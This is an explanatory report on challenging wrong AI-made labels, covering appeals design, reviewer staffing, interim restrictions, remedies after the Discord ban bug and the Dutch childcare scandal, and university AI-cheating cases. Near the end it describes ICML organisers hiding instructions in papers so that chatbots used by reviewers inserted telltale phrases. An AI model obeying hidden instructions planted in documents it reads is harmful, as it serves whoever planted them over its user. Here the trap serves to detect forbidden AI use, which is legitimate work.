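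Participants rated the procedure as considerably fairer when Kim could appeal, and the overall ratings didn't differ significantly between an appeal to the same system and an appeal to a new person. But the gain came mainly from agreement that Kim could get the decision corrected, which is close to saying that an appeal existed. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's voice in the process at an average of −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 if the same system reconsidered and −0.65 if a new person did, so even with a human reviewer they didn't think Kim had much of a say. They did rate the human review higher on ethical grounds.

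Having a person check the bank's original decision made no detectable difference in that study. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) later found that human involvement can affect people's views. Its 223 participants, asked about a city's search for illegal holiday rentals, rated a combination of human and software as more able and more benevolent than software alone. The results may differ because the bank employee stepped in only when the software was unsure, which may have seemed like too little involvement.

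In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues had people choose between review processes that varied in who reviewed the decision, how they reviewed it and how long it took. People preferred human review, a chance to take part and a timely answer.

All these studies measure people's opinions, mostly about imaginary cases, rather than whether reviews correct mistakes. A company could get good ratings with a friendly reviewer who never reverses a decision, so it also needs the test with known cases.

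### Second appeals and outside review

A second appeal catches some of the mistakes the first reviewer missed, but only if the second reviewer thinks independently. Suppose reviewers uphold 20% of the wrong labels they see. If the second reviewer works independently, 4% of wrong labels survive both stages. If half of second reviewers adopt the earlier conclusion, 12% survive. Second reviewers should form a view of the file before reading the first reviewer's reasons.

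If a tenth of 100,000 appellants went on to a second review, and each review took an hour, the second stage would take 10,000 hours. An organisation can reasonably limit this stage to cases involving a severe penalty, new evidence or a failure to follow its own procedure.

Internal reviewers still work for the organisation whose decision they are judging. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) looks for lessons in administrative law, which governs how people challenge government decisions and offers several kinds of outside review. An ombudsman, such as those that hear student complaints in some countries, investigates and usually recommends a result. A tribunal can often decide the case afresh and replace the original decision with its own. A court normally considers only whether the decision was lawful, as the judge did in Orion Newby's case, and going to court costs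 far more.

Private companies can add their own panels, and the EU's Digital Services Act also provides for certified out-of-court bodies to hear disputes with platforms. Meta's Oversight Board publishes the reasons for its decisions, but it hears only a tiny fraction of users' appeals. In a survey experiment, American Facebook users regarded expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, but whether they agreed with the outcome affected their judgment of legitimacy even more.

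An outside body does the most good when its rulings also help people who never appealed. The rulings against Robodebt were unpublished and didn't do this. An organisation that loses an outside appeal should have to publish the result, with names removed, and reopen earlier cases that had the same fault.

Outside reviewers need access to the evidence, including any detection methods the company keeps from its users. The company should also pay a fixed amount towards the review body's costs, because a fee for each case would give the body a reason to please whichever side chooses it.

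### How many reviewers, and how long

The number of reviewers needed follows from a simple formula:

reviewers = appeals × minutes per appeal / (60 × hours per reviewer)

If a company receives 100,000 appeals in half a year and spends 20 minutes on each, the reviews take about 33,000 hours. A reviewer who spends 900 hours on appeals in that time can complete 2,700, so the company needs about 37 reviewers. At ten minutes per appeal it would need 19, and at 40 minutes it would need 74. By comparison, TransUnion's staffing in 2021 allowed 32 seconds per disputed item.

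Thirty-seven reviewers is the minimum, because they can clear about 3,800 appeals a week, roughly as many as arrive. If a faulty update brings in an extra 10,000 appeals, everyone who appeals afterwards waits about two and a half weeks longer, and the delay never shrinks. With 45 reviewers, the company could clear the backlog in about 12 weeks.

Checking flags before acting on them would reduce the number of appeals, but it wouldn't always save staff time, because most people who are flagged never appeal.

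Published time limits, which Abiri recommends, help only if missing them has consequences for the organisation. These could resemble the credit bureaus' duty to delete information they can't verify in time. For example, a company could promise to decide within ten days or restore the account on the eleventh, unless a named manager certifies that restoring it would be dangerous.

### Machine-written appeals

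A chatbot can write a polite, detailed and false appeal in seconds, so a few people can now submit a large number of appeals. One defence is to make appealing take more effort. In a four-month randomised experiment in a Reddit community of more than 29 million users, one group had to supply extra information before a moderator would read their appeals. Moderators had to look at only 30% of that group's appeals, and fewer than 10% of the abusively worded ones. Yet they granted about as many appeals as in the control group, which suggests that few deserving people gave up.

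That result may not last. The extra questions filtered out people who couldn't be bothered to answer, whereas a chatbot can answer them at almost no cost. Other defences have different weaknesses:

| Defence | What it stops | Cost to honest appellants |
|---|---|---|
| Extra questions | Careless or insincere appeals | Time, and a barrier for people who write with difficulty |
| Proof of identity | One person appealing under many names | Excludes people without documents and hands more data to the company that banned them |
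| Refundable deposit | Mass filing | Excludes people without spare money or a bank card |
| One open appeal per label | Repeated filing | Little, if they can add evidence later |
| Software that discards AI-written appeals | Some machine-written text | Penalises people who used a chatbot for help with the language |

The last defence is the worst because it answers a complaint about one unreliable label with another. Whether the text is machine-written also has no bearing on whether the person is innocent.

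Limiting each label to one open appeal is the best starting point. An AI company knows whom it has labelled, so it can put a single-use code in each notice. If it flags 5,945 accounts, it can receive at most 5,945 first appeals, which two or three reviewers could handle in half a year. An abuser who runs 1,000 accounts could still file 1,000 appeals, but the company can review those accounts together if it has good evidence that they belong to the same person.

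If bulk appeals still arrive in large numbers, a filter should decide how much attention each appeal gets, but every appeal should get some. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 appeals are honest and the rest are bulk filings, and a filter removes 90% of the bulk appeals and 5% of the honest ones. At 20 minutes per full review, staff would spend 9,000 hours on the remaining 27,000 appeals instead of about 33,000 hours on all of them. But 1,000 honest people would lose their review. Spending two minutes on each of the 73,000 discarded appeals would take another 2,400 hours and give staff a chance to find the honest ones. The company would then need about 13 reviewers instead of 37.

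### Whether the penalty waits

Whether a penalty applies while an appeal is pending can matter more than the final result. Someone who wins after three months may already have lost a client or missed an academic term. Columbia University's *Contestability and Law* discusses *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which New York City had stopped John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing. The US Supreme Court ruled in his favor because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on. Six years later, the Court let officials stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before his hearing.

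Other laws handle the period during a dispute differently. In the US, a credit card holder may withhold a disputed amount while the card issuer investigates, but must pay the rest of the bill. Under US copyright law, a website that receives a complaint generally takes the material down. If the person who posted it objects, the website puts it back after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

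The formula for the standard of proof also shows when a penalty should apply immediately. Let p be the probability that the person is guilty, a the daily harm the penalty does to an innocent person, and b the daily harm a guilty person does if nothing stops them. An immediate penalty is better when p > a/(a + b). A partial restriction harms an innocent person less than a full penalty would, and it lets a guilty person do less harm than no penalty would.

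Suppose a ban costs an innocent customer $50 a day and an abuser does $200 of damage a day. Blocking only security-related requests costs the innocent customer $10 a day and leaves the abuser able to do $20 of damage. Over a ten-day review, the expected harm per account is:

| During the review | Software flag only (16% guilty) | After a person confirms the flag (90% guilty) |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | $420 | $50 |
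| No restriction | $320 | $1,800 |
| Security requests blocked | $116 | $190 |

The 16% comes from the earlier example of a million accounts. When the only evidence is a software flag, the partial restriction is clearly the best of the three options and a full ban is the worst. Once a person has checked the case and found strong evidence, the full ban is best. If the company bans someone immediately on weak evidence because lives may be at risk, it should complete the review within hours.

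Averaging harm by day hides large losses on a single day. A researcher locked out of an account can lose little for nine days and then miss a grant deadline on the tenth. An appeal form should therefore ask whether anything urgent depends on the account, and reviewers should take those cases first. The company can ask for evidence of the deadline so that abusers can't get priority just by claiming to have one.

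A university is usually right to wait until an appeal against an AI-use flag ends before imposing a zero or a suspension, because the essay is already in and the delay does almost no harm. Withholding the mark in the meantime is a partial restriction, but a heavy one if the student needs the mark to graduate or keep a scholarship. In that case the university could award a provisional mark and revise it if the student loses the appeal.

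Delaying a penalty until an appeal is decided gives guilty people a reason to appeal even if they expect to lose. The organisation can reduce this incentive by applying the same interim restriction to everyone it flags, whether or not they appeal, and by deciding appeals quickly. It shouldn't punish people for losing an appeal, since that would also deter innocent people who doubt they can prove their case.

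## Putting a wrong label right

A wrong label can lock someone out of an account, cost them money, stay on their record and reach other organisations that act on it. Each of these effects has to be repaired separately. The seven remedies are removing the label, restoring access and data, refunding money, clearing the record, telling everyone who received the label, compensating for other losses, and preventing the label from being applied again.

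### One wrong flag, seven repairs

Suppose a university runs its own AI detector, so it both labels the work and decides the consequences. In March it flags an essay, gives the student a zero, locks her out of the course site, charges her $250 to repeat the course and puts a misconduct note on her transcript. It also reports the finding to a scholarship committee, which withdraws a $3,000 award, and to a second university, which rejects her application for a master's degree. In June she wins her appeal by showing her drafts.

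| Remedy | What the university does for her | If it kept no list of recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the label | Withdraws the finding and gives the essay a proper mark | Still works |
| Restore access and data | Reopens the course site with her notes and coursework | Still works |
| Refund money | Returns the $250 | Still works |
| Clear the record | Deletes the note from her transcript and its own files | Works only for its own files |
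| Tell recipients | Asks the committee and the second university to reconsider | Fails |
| Compensate for loss | Pays for the lost award and the lost year | Partly fails, because she may be unable to link those losses to the label |
| Stop the label returning | Exempts the essay from new scans and gets recipients to delete their copies | Partly fails, because copies survive elsewhere |

Telling recipients is urgent, because by June the committee may have given the $3,000 to someone else and the second university may have filled its places. After that, only compensation can help. The university should have told both of them about the appeal when she made it, much as American credit bureaus must mark an entry as disputed.

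The correction should say that the finding was wrong and ask the recipient to delete the finding, reconsider any decision based on it and alert anyone they told. A message saying only that the case is closed would let a reader suspect that she was cleared on a technicality. The university should ask her before sending anything, because the correction could reveal the accusation to someone who never read the original report.

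Without a list of who was told about the accusation, the university could write to every institution she might have applied to. If there are 40 and only two had heard of the accusation, it would be telling the other 38 for the first time. It could instead give her a signed letter to show people, but she would have to guess who needs to see it.

Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or deletes personal data to tell everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It must also name the recipients if the person asks. This is better than the American credit rule, which leaves the consumer to name them. An organisation with no list of recipients could still claim that notifying them is impossible, but a simple log of who received the label, when and in what words would prevent that.

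It is better still for the university to give recipients a link to the current finding instead of sending copies. After a reversal, they will see the new finding the next time they look. The university still has to contact anyone who has already made a decision based on the old one.

### Correcting everyone a fault touched

Some successful appeals reveal a fault that affected thousands of people. Discord, a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users, had such a fault in 2026. According to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), the company said the fault had wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts since May, plus 200 more over a weekend in early July. Its technology chief gave the figures as about 8,000 plus 200 in an apology quoted by GMX.

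Discord's software compares uploaded images with known harmful material. It can wrongly match harmless images, so an employee is supposed to check each match while the software pauses the person's uploads. A fault turned that pause into a ban and stopped the software from lifting the ban after an employee had cleared the image. Users lost their accounts over images of chessboards, spreadsheets and Minecraft inventories. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a user who said that Discord had permanently suspended them for child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot.

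The fault lasted about two months, and Discord acknowledged it on 7 July, after users noticed the pattern and complained on X. If it began on 1 May, the earliest date that fits, it caused about 130 bans a day. The 200 bans over the July weekend were therefore probably no more than usual, but people had started discussing their bans in public. Discord could have found the fault much earlier by counting the accounts that stayed banned after an employee had cleared the image, since that count should always be zero.

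Once it understood the fault, Discord restored accounts whether or not their owners had appealed. If one in 20 of the 8,400 people banned had appealed and won, appeals alone would have restored 420 accounts and left nearly 8,000 people banned. Discord says it unbanned everyone affected, but a community note on X, a correction added by users, disputes this.

Restoring an account may not be enough after an accusation this serious. American platforms must report apparent child abuse images to a national clearing house, which passes reports to the police. The published coverage doesn't say whether Discord had reported any of these users. If it had, it would need to withdraw those reports as well as restore the accounts.

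Discord could reverse the whole group because the fault identified the people affected. A faulty update usually flags guilty people along with innocent ones. Suppose a new version of a classifier flagged 10,000 accounts before an appeal exposed the fault. The company can run the previous version on the same conversations. If that version also flags 4,000 of the accounts, those flags can stand for now, and the company should reverse the other 6,000 and write to their owners. It can do this only if it has kept the conversations and recorded which version flagged each account.

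### Learning from successful appeals

Each reversal should lead to a change in the system, and the right change depends on why the label was wrong. If a stranger had taken over the account, the company needs better login checks, not a new classifier. If a student's drafts outweighed a reasonable AI-detection score, the university should ask for drafts before it accuses anyone. Retraining helps when the software misclassified the material it had, for example by labeling a repair manual as an attack plan. A reversal that happened only because the company missed its own deadline isn't evidence of whether the label was right, so the company shouldn't train on it.

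Even carefully sorted reversals are a biased sample of a classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier wrongly bans 600 hobbyists who repair devices and 400 people who write in a second language. If 30% of the hobbyists and 5% of the second-language writers appeal, and every appeal succeeds, the company gets 180 reversals from hobbyists and 20 from second-language writers. Hobbyists make up 60% of the mistakes but 90% of the new training examples, so the next version will probably improve much more for hobbyists.

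The company can correct for this by weighting each reversal by one divided by that group's appeal rate. Each hobbyist's reversal then counts 3.3 times and each second-language writer's counts 20 times, which recovers the original 600 and 400. But the company needs a random audit of flags to learn the appeal rates, and no weighting can recover a group in which nobody appeals. Appeals also don't reveal abusers the classifier missed, so a system that learned only from appeals would become steadily more lenient.

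Thresholds need the same audit. Suppose a company bans accounts that score above 0.90 and requires a 90% probability of guilt. Reversals alone couldn't show how often flags in each score range are wrong, so the company investigates 200 random flags with scores between 0.90 and 0.95 and finds that 120 were wrong. Of 200 flags with higher scores, 10 were wrong. The company should stop banning accounts in the lower range, where only 40% of flags are right, and use a milder restriction until someone has read the conversations.

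### What challenges usually achieve

Organisations change their systems more often than they make amends to the people affected. Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI systems and sorted the results into relief for individuals, changes to the system, wider reforms, and minimal or unresolved outcomes. One dispute can have several results.

| Result | Disputes, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| People got money or had their earlier position restored | 7 |
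| The organisation repaired or withdrew the system | 21 |
| Wider change to policies, laws or services | 15 |
| Symbolic change or none | 6 |
| Still unresolved, at least in part | 16 |

The study records no relief for individuals in 16 of the 21 disputes that changed a system. Some of these had no victims to compensate, as when Apple dropped a plan to scan users' photos before the scanning began. The count of seven may be slightly high, because it includes a dispute over software that allegedly helped McDonald's underpay workers, and the study's summary describes those proceedings as ongoing.

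An organisation can correct wrong decisions quickly and completely when it has other decisions to use instead. In August 2020 a grading algorithm lowered nearly 40% of British A-level results. Within days the government restored the teachers' grades, and students didn't have to appeal one by one. In contrast, Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace a formula that set disabled people's care budgets and to improve their appeal rights, but in March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt because it still hadn't done so. Arkansas repaid people whose home care a similar system had cut, but resisted an audit of the system.

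### Late compensation in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how serious the consequences can be when errors are corrected years late. Between 2013 and 2019 the tax authority wrongly demanded that parents repay childcare benefits, and its software treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry.

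Parents had to apply for compensation by the end of 2023, and about 69,500 did, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site. Anyone who clearly qualified received €30,000 after a quick first check. A full assessment of the whole file could then raise the amount. Parents who had lost more, such as a home or an income, could claim further damages afterwards.

By the end of 2025, the Dutch government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and paid them an average of about €40,400 each, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house. About 60% received exactly €30,000. The first check had wrongly rejected about a third of the recognised parents (14,805), whom the full assessment later accepted. A quick check allows early payment, but the people it rejects should automatically get a second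 review.

Parents who were tired of waiting went to court. Judges set the government 17,937 deadlines, and it missed 14,083 of them (79%), even though it usually had to pay a penalty for missing one. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The ministry conceded that it had built a system that couldn't handle so many claims, and the penalties didn't give it the staff to decide them faster.

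More than 20,000 parents had applied for further damages by 1 June 2026. At the old pace, the committee assessing actual losses would have needed another ten to 20 years, so the ministry moved its queue to two faster routes. One is a government desk that pays standard amounts for particular kinds of loss. The other is a foundation that reaches settlements with parents. The foundation was closing about 300 cases a month but needed to close at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). By October the government looked unable to meet its target of compensating everyone by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) puts the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million.

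The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, including just over €1.7 billion in basic compensation. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion in total, or about €258,000 per recognised parent. That is more than six times the average payment, but the budget also covers further damages, debt relief and help for families.

The delay also made it harder to tell who had been wronged. Officials had stopped some parents' benefits for supposedly ignoring letters, and years later they couldn't always show they had sent any. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The minister responsible rejected this because the mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied. She also refused to repeat the assessments, since that would unsettle parents and cause more delay. Her refusal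 is defensible, but it means nobody will know how many payments were mistaken.

The government did better at telling other organisations. When it recognises a parent as a victim, it notifies public creditors, who then cancel qualifying debts from before 31 December 2020, according to 1848.nl, a site that republishes Dutch parliamentary papers. The parent doesn't have to approach each creditor.

### A fixed payment for each wrong label

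One way to avoid such delays is to pay the same sum for every wrong label, without asking people to prove what they lost. Fixed payments also give the organisation that runs the labelling system a reason to make fewer mistakes.

Let K be the payment, a the share of wrongly labelled people who appeal, and r the share of their appeals that the operator grants. Each wrong label then costs the operator K × a × r on average. If K is $200, a is 10% and r is 80%, the average cost is $16. In the earlier example of a million screened accounts, the 4,995 wrong flags would cost about $80,000. An operator that cared only about these payments would therefore spend up to about $40,000 on a classifier that made half as many errors.

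It could save the same $40,000 at no cost by granting half as many valid appeals. A higher payment strengthens both incentives equally.

Outside checks can remove an operator's financial incentive to refuse valid appeals. Suppose an independent body re-examines a random 5% of refused appeals and fines the operator for each wrong refusal. If refusing a valid appeal saves $200 and risks the fine one time in 20, the fine must exceed $4,000 to make refusal unprofitable. The operator could still discourage people from appealing, for instance by hiding the form.

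A more thorough solution is to charge the operator for all its wrong labels, including those nobody contests. An outside auditor would investigate a random sample of flags, estimate the total number of wrong ones and charge $200 for each, about $1 million in the example. The money would go into a fund for the people affected. The operator would then gain nothing by refusing or discouraging appeals. But it might replace bans with quiet restrictions that don't count as labels, or raise its threshold until it catches too few abusers, since it pays nothing for those it misses. The audit would also have to cover restrictions and missed cases.

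Any cash payment also attracts false claims. After an earlier wave of mistaken bans, Discord gave the people affected three months of its paid service, according to TechIssuesToday. Free service costs the company little and attracts few false claims, but it is worth nothing to someone who has left the platform.

A flat payment of $200 would be generous to someone who lost a holiday plan but far too little for a student who lost a $3,000 scholarship. The Dutch scheme lets parents ask for an individual calculation when the standard amounts fall well short of their losses, but they must then show that the scandal caused the loss and how large it was. The same arrangement would be reasonable for AI labels, provided the flat sum is paid automatically and people who accept it can still claim more.

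## AI-use flags worked through

A university case over an AI-use flag begins when a marker receives an AI-use score, and a few cases end in court. The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025) reports almost 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI at British universities in 2023–24, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 a year earlier. That count leaves out students who were cleared after an investigation and those who cheated without being caught, and it may include some who did nothing wrong.

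### Opening a case

A marker who sees a high AI-detector score can ignore it, talk to the student or refer the case for investigation. The choice should depend on whether other evidence also suggests AI use. Washington State University ran 148,547 pieces of student work through Turnitin's AI detector in autumn 2024. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, a memo to teaching staff, calculated that a false positive rate of 1% would mean about 1,485 wrong flags. That is the maximum for that rate, since it assumes that students wrote everything themselves. In 33% of the AI cases they heard between 2023 and 2025, the university's hearing boards cleared the student because the accuser's only evidence was a detector's output.

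Australian Catholic University (ACU) had the same problem on a larger scale. According to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025), it registered nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. One nursing student's transcript was marked "results withheld" for six months while she was applying for graduate jobs. The university said the figures were substantially overstated. In an ABC report republished by RNZ (2025), it said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and had immediately dismissed any that relied on Turnitin's detector alone. Even if the true total was half the reported one, about 750 referrals were dismissed.

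Australian Catholic University's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* already told staff not to refer an allegation on the score alone, but staff evidently did so anyway. Someone needs to enforce a rule like this when staff refer a case, before the university contacts the student.

A score can also influence how a marker reads an essay. According to Newsday, Orion Newby's professor at Adelphi reported the 100% score and said he felt the essay didn't sound like Newby, or like any student. Newby is autistic and had worked on the essay with a tutor from the university's support programme, which could explain an unfamiliar voice. If markers write down their concerns before they open the detector's report, a panel can tell how much the score influenced them.

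Universities should investigate carefully even when the penalty is mild. Adelphi described Newby's plagiarism workshop as non-disciplinary, but a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion. ACU has a lesser finding of "poor academic practice", which it records for future reference but doesn't call misconduct. Findings like these are a sensible way to treat beginners, provided the university is as sure of the facts as it would be for a formal offence.

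### Telling the student

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews student complaints in England and Wales. Its *Casework note* advises universities to tell the student in writing which rule they may have broken and why the university thinks so. It also advises them to share all the evidence, including detector reports, and to say whether they suspect the whole work or part of it.

The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes a case in which a university called an international student to a viva, an oral examination, after Turnitin flagged some coursework. The university shared none of its evidence beforehand and didn't invite a written reply, although its own procedure required it to. The examiners asked about the subject but not about how the student had done the work, and the university then relied on the viva alone. The OIA upheld the student's complaint.

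That student also said that too much time had passed to remember the work well. NDTV's *Australian university caught using AI to wrongly accuse students of cheating* reports that ACU told students about allegations at the end of the semester. Delay weakens the university's evidence as well as the student's. In the earlier example, a student who had used AI was five times as likely as an honest one to be unable to explain the essay. If, after four months, 60% of students who used AI and 40% of honest students can't explain theirs, those who used AI are only one and a half times as likely to fail.

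Interviews also need an agreed record. Newby's professor reported that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant, but Newby says he told the professor that a tutor had helped with his grammar. In another complaint, the OIA found that a panel had misreported an international student's viva. The panel believed the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed only that the student had used Google to find synonyms.

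### How much each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | Weight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detector score | A reason to look further | Doesn't show what kind of help the student had |
| Marker's sense of the style | Weak alone | Tutoring, disability and a second language all affect style |
| Resemblance to a chatbot's answer | Weak | Standard questions get standard answers |
| References to works that don't exist | Strong evidence that AI supplied the references, weaker evidence that it wrote the essay | A careless student can garble a real reference |
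| Version history showing gradual work | Strong, for the student | A student can retype a chatbot's text |
| Notes and annotated sources | Fairly strong, for the student | Many honest students keep none |
| The student's earlier essays | Moderate | Students improve and get different help |
| Prompt oral discussion | Fairly strong, either way | Nerves, disability and language difficulties |
| Recorded admission | Strong | The student may be admitting to permitted help |

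The University of Minnesota's expulsion of Haishan Yang rested on several kinds of evidence. In August 2024 Yang, a doctoral student, took an eight-hour exam that forbade AI. Four graders suspected him, and one found that an AI program gave comparable answers. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the hearing panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. The panel didn't rely on detector evidence.

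The Cheat Sheet's newsletter post *Student Says He Was Expelled Over False Accusation of AI Use* finds the overall case against Yang strong but calls the comparison with ChatGPT's answers far from convincing. The graders' judgment deserves similar caution, because nobody had measured how often they were wrong. Davis cites research in which even experts who regularly use AI mistook at least 4% of human texts for AI writing. If the graders had seen ChatGPT's answers before rereading Yang's, their impression would rest partly on the resemblance, so the two would not be fully independent evidence.

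Invented references are harder to explain, but they don't settle a case. One postgraduate was accused after Turnitin flagged their essay and false references were found in it. The student said they had recorded their sources wrongly, and supplied the correct ones with earlier versions of the essay. The university found against them without showing why the explanation was unconvincing. After the OIA raised concerns, the university offered to consider the case again, and the student accepted.

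A panel that compares an essay with earlier work has to show the student which work it used. One panel found against an autistic student partly because of such a comparison, although it hadn't shared all of the essays. The student had offered planning notes and pointed out that the software had flagged a previous essay that the university accepted as their own. The earlier flag is relevant because a detector can wrongly flag the same writer repeatedly. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, and the university found no misconduct when it reconsidered the case.

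Universities can ask for too much. ACU's officers told accused students to submit their notes and their complete internet search histories, according to Dataconomy. A search history can reveal a person's health, religion and private life, and it proves little about AI use. The flagged document's edit history is more useful and less intrusive.

In one OIA case, an MBA student complained that a marker's feedback was partly AI-generated and offered a detector's result as proof. The university replied that such tools aren't conclusive, and the OIA agreed that it could reasonably give more weight to the marker's own account. A university that takes this view when a member of staff is accused should give the same consideration to a student's account of how they did their work.

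### The decision and the appeals

Panels often reach a defensible conclusion but don't explain it. In the autistic student's case, the panel gave too few reasons for its finding and didn't explain the penalty. The OIA expects a university to say why a lesser penalty wouldn't be enough. Another student admitted in a viva to using AI in a dissertation without declaring it, and hoped for some credit for being honest. The OIA let the mark of zero stand because the policy was clear and the university had considered the viva, the draft notes and the student's replies.

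Yang's panel expelled him on the standard of "more likely than not", which is too low for so heavy a penalty.

The next step is an internal appeal. At Adelphi, the officer who had made the original decision ruled on Newby's appeal and rejected it within two days. Australian Catholic University has better rules for its most serious cases. Its *General Academic Integrity matters* bars anyone who took part in the referral or investigation from sitting on the committee that decides the case. An appeal can also fail because the university considers only narrow grounds. In the case of the late viva, the university dismissed the appeal because "the grounds had not been met", without really responding to what the student had said about Grammarly.

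A student's options outside the university depend on where they live. In England and Wales, a student can complain to the OIA for free within 12 months of the end of the internal steps. OIA figures for 2025 show 4,234 complaints of all kinds and an average of 81 days to deal with one. In the five summaries about accused students, the OIA upheld two complaints, partly upheld one and rejected one, and the other was settled. The OIA chose these cases as lessons, so they don't show a typical student's chances. AI complaints remain few, possibly because many first offences bring only a light penalty.

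An American student usually has to sue. Newby sued Adelphi University in July 2025 and won on 28 January 2026. His mother says the family spent a six-figure sum. According to FindLaw's *Newby v. Adelphi University*, the judge found that an email the professor sent Newby after the decision undermined the professor's own accusation, so the finding had no rational basis. She also objected that Adelphi had broken its own rules.

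Five days later, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld Yang's expulsion. He complained of interruptions, time limits and a link to AI-generated evidence that arrived only at the end of the hearing. The court replied that he had received months of notice and a full hearing, where an advocate represented him and both sides questioned witnesses.

Both courts considered whether the university had followed its rules and had enough evidence for its finding, but neither decided whether the student had used AI. An innocent student can therefore lose in court if the university ran a careful hearing, so the quality of the first panel matters more than any later right to sue.

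### Keeping or dropping the detector

Several universities have left Turnitin, but their reasons vary too much to show a shared judgment about AI detection. Times Higher Education's *More universities end Turnitin contracts as concerns mount* (2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster are leaving after Southampton did. Southampton objected to proposed terms that would have let the company train AI on students' work; Turnitin denies the accusation. Westminster wanted one coursework system instead of two. Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) gives cost, privacy, equity and effectiveness as the Canadian university's reasons; it had not enabled the AI detector. Portsmouth renewed its licence in August 2026, citing its marking workflows.

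ACU stopped using its AI detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. Washington State kept Turnitin's plagiarism checker but cancelled the AI detector in February 2026, citing false flags, students' distress and results that only instructors could see. In *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, Ansari (2026) examined 55 policy documents from universities, publishers and other bodies. Of the 23 that took a position on detectors, 16 rejected them, five accepted them only as an indicator and one required them. The sample leans towards Britain, so the figures show the direction of policy better than its extent.

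There is still a good case for detectors. The leading commercial ones almost never flag text from before ChatGPT, and they apply the same test to every essay. Markers relying on their own suspicions may single out students whose style surprises them, and their error rate is harder to measure. Undetected cheating also harms honest students, who compete for the same grades and jobs. Dropping the software doesn't stop accusations. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of all 140 British universities' procedures, finds that universities increasingly rely on declarations, vivas and admissions, with fewer safeguards than student unions might expect.

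Commercial "humanizer" tools defeat AI detectors, so the detectors mostly catch students who didn't try to hide anything. The more serious problem is how staff use the scores. ACU's staff had been warned, but students still faced investigations that began with only a score. A university should switch its detector off unless it can enforce a rule requiring other evidence, in which case it may reasonably keep the detector to flag work for closer reading.

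### Marks on published work

Writers and job applicants have even less procedure to rely on than students. An editor who suspects a writer of using AI may cancel the commission, and an applicant whose cover letter a detector flags may never hear why they were rejected. In Europe, the applicant can at least ask the employer for the data it holds on them.

In 2024, Meta began to label images "Made with AI" if their files carried certain markers. Editing tools add these markers even for small repairs, so photographers, including the former White House photographer Pete Souza, complained that real photographs were being labeled. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and later moved the label into a menu for images that AI had only edited. These changes helped all the affected photographers at once, which individual appeals could not have done.

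Platforms differ in how they handle individual mistakes. Pinterest, which began marking images "AI modified" in 2025, promised an appeal for people whose work it mislabelled. YouTube relies mainly on uploaders to declare realistic AI content, but it may add a label itself if they don't. The music service Deezer tags tracks it detects as AI-generated and keeps them out of recommendations. A wrong tag would lose a musician listeners, so it deserves the same fuller procedure as a penalty.

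Conference reviewers have faced the toughest sanction. In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, hid instructions in submitted papers for chatbots to include particular phrases in a review. They then rejected nearly 500 papers by people whose reviews contained the phrases and who had agreed to review without AI. A person is very unlikely to write such phrases by chance, so this evidence is far stronger than a judgment about style. It also shows that the paper was given to a chatbot, which was the forbidden act. However, the rejections also penalised co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

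### What European and Chinese law offer a maker

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way, and requires those who use it to make deepfakes to disclose that they did. AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest must also be disclosed, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt from the marking requirement. Article 50 does not give anyone a right to contest an incorrect mark.

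A voluntary code of practice supplements Article 50. Its first draft, from December 2025, asked signatories to let people report missing or mistaken labels on deepfakes and text that the signatories publish. This may not help a photographer whose own picture a platform has mislabelled.

The photographer may do better under other European laws. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons and hear complaints when they remove a post or reduce its visibility. A label alone may not trigger these duties, but a label that removes a song from recommendations probably would. The GDPR's right to correct inaccurate personal data may also help, because a "made with AI" label on a named photographer's picture is a factual statement about the work that can be false, unlike a record of a detector's score.

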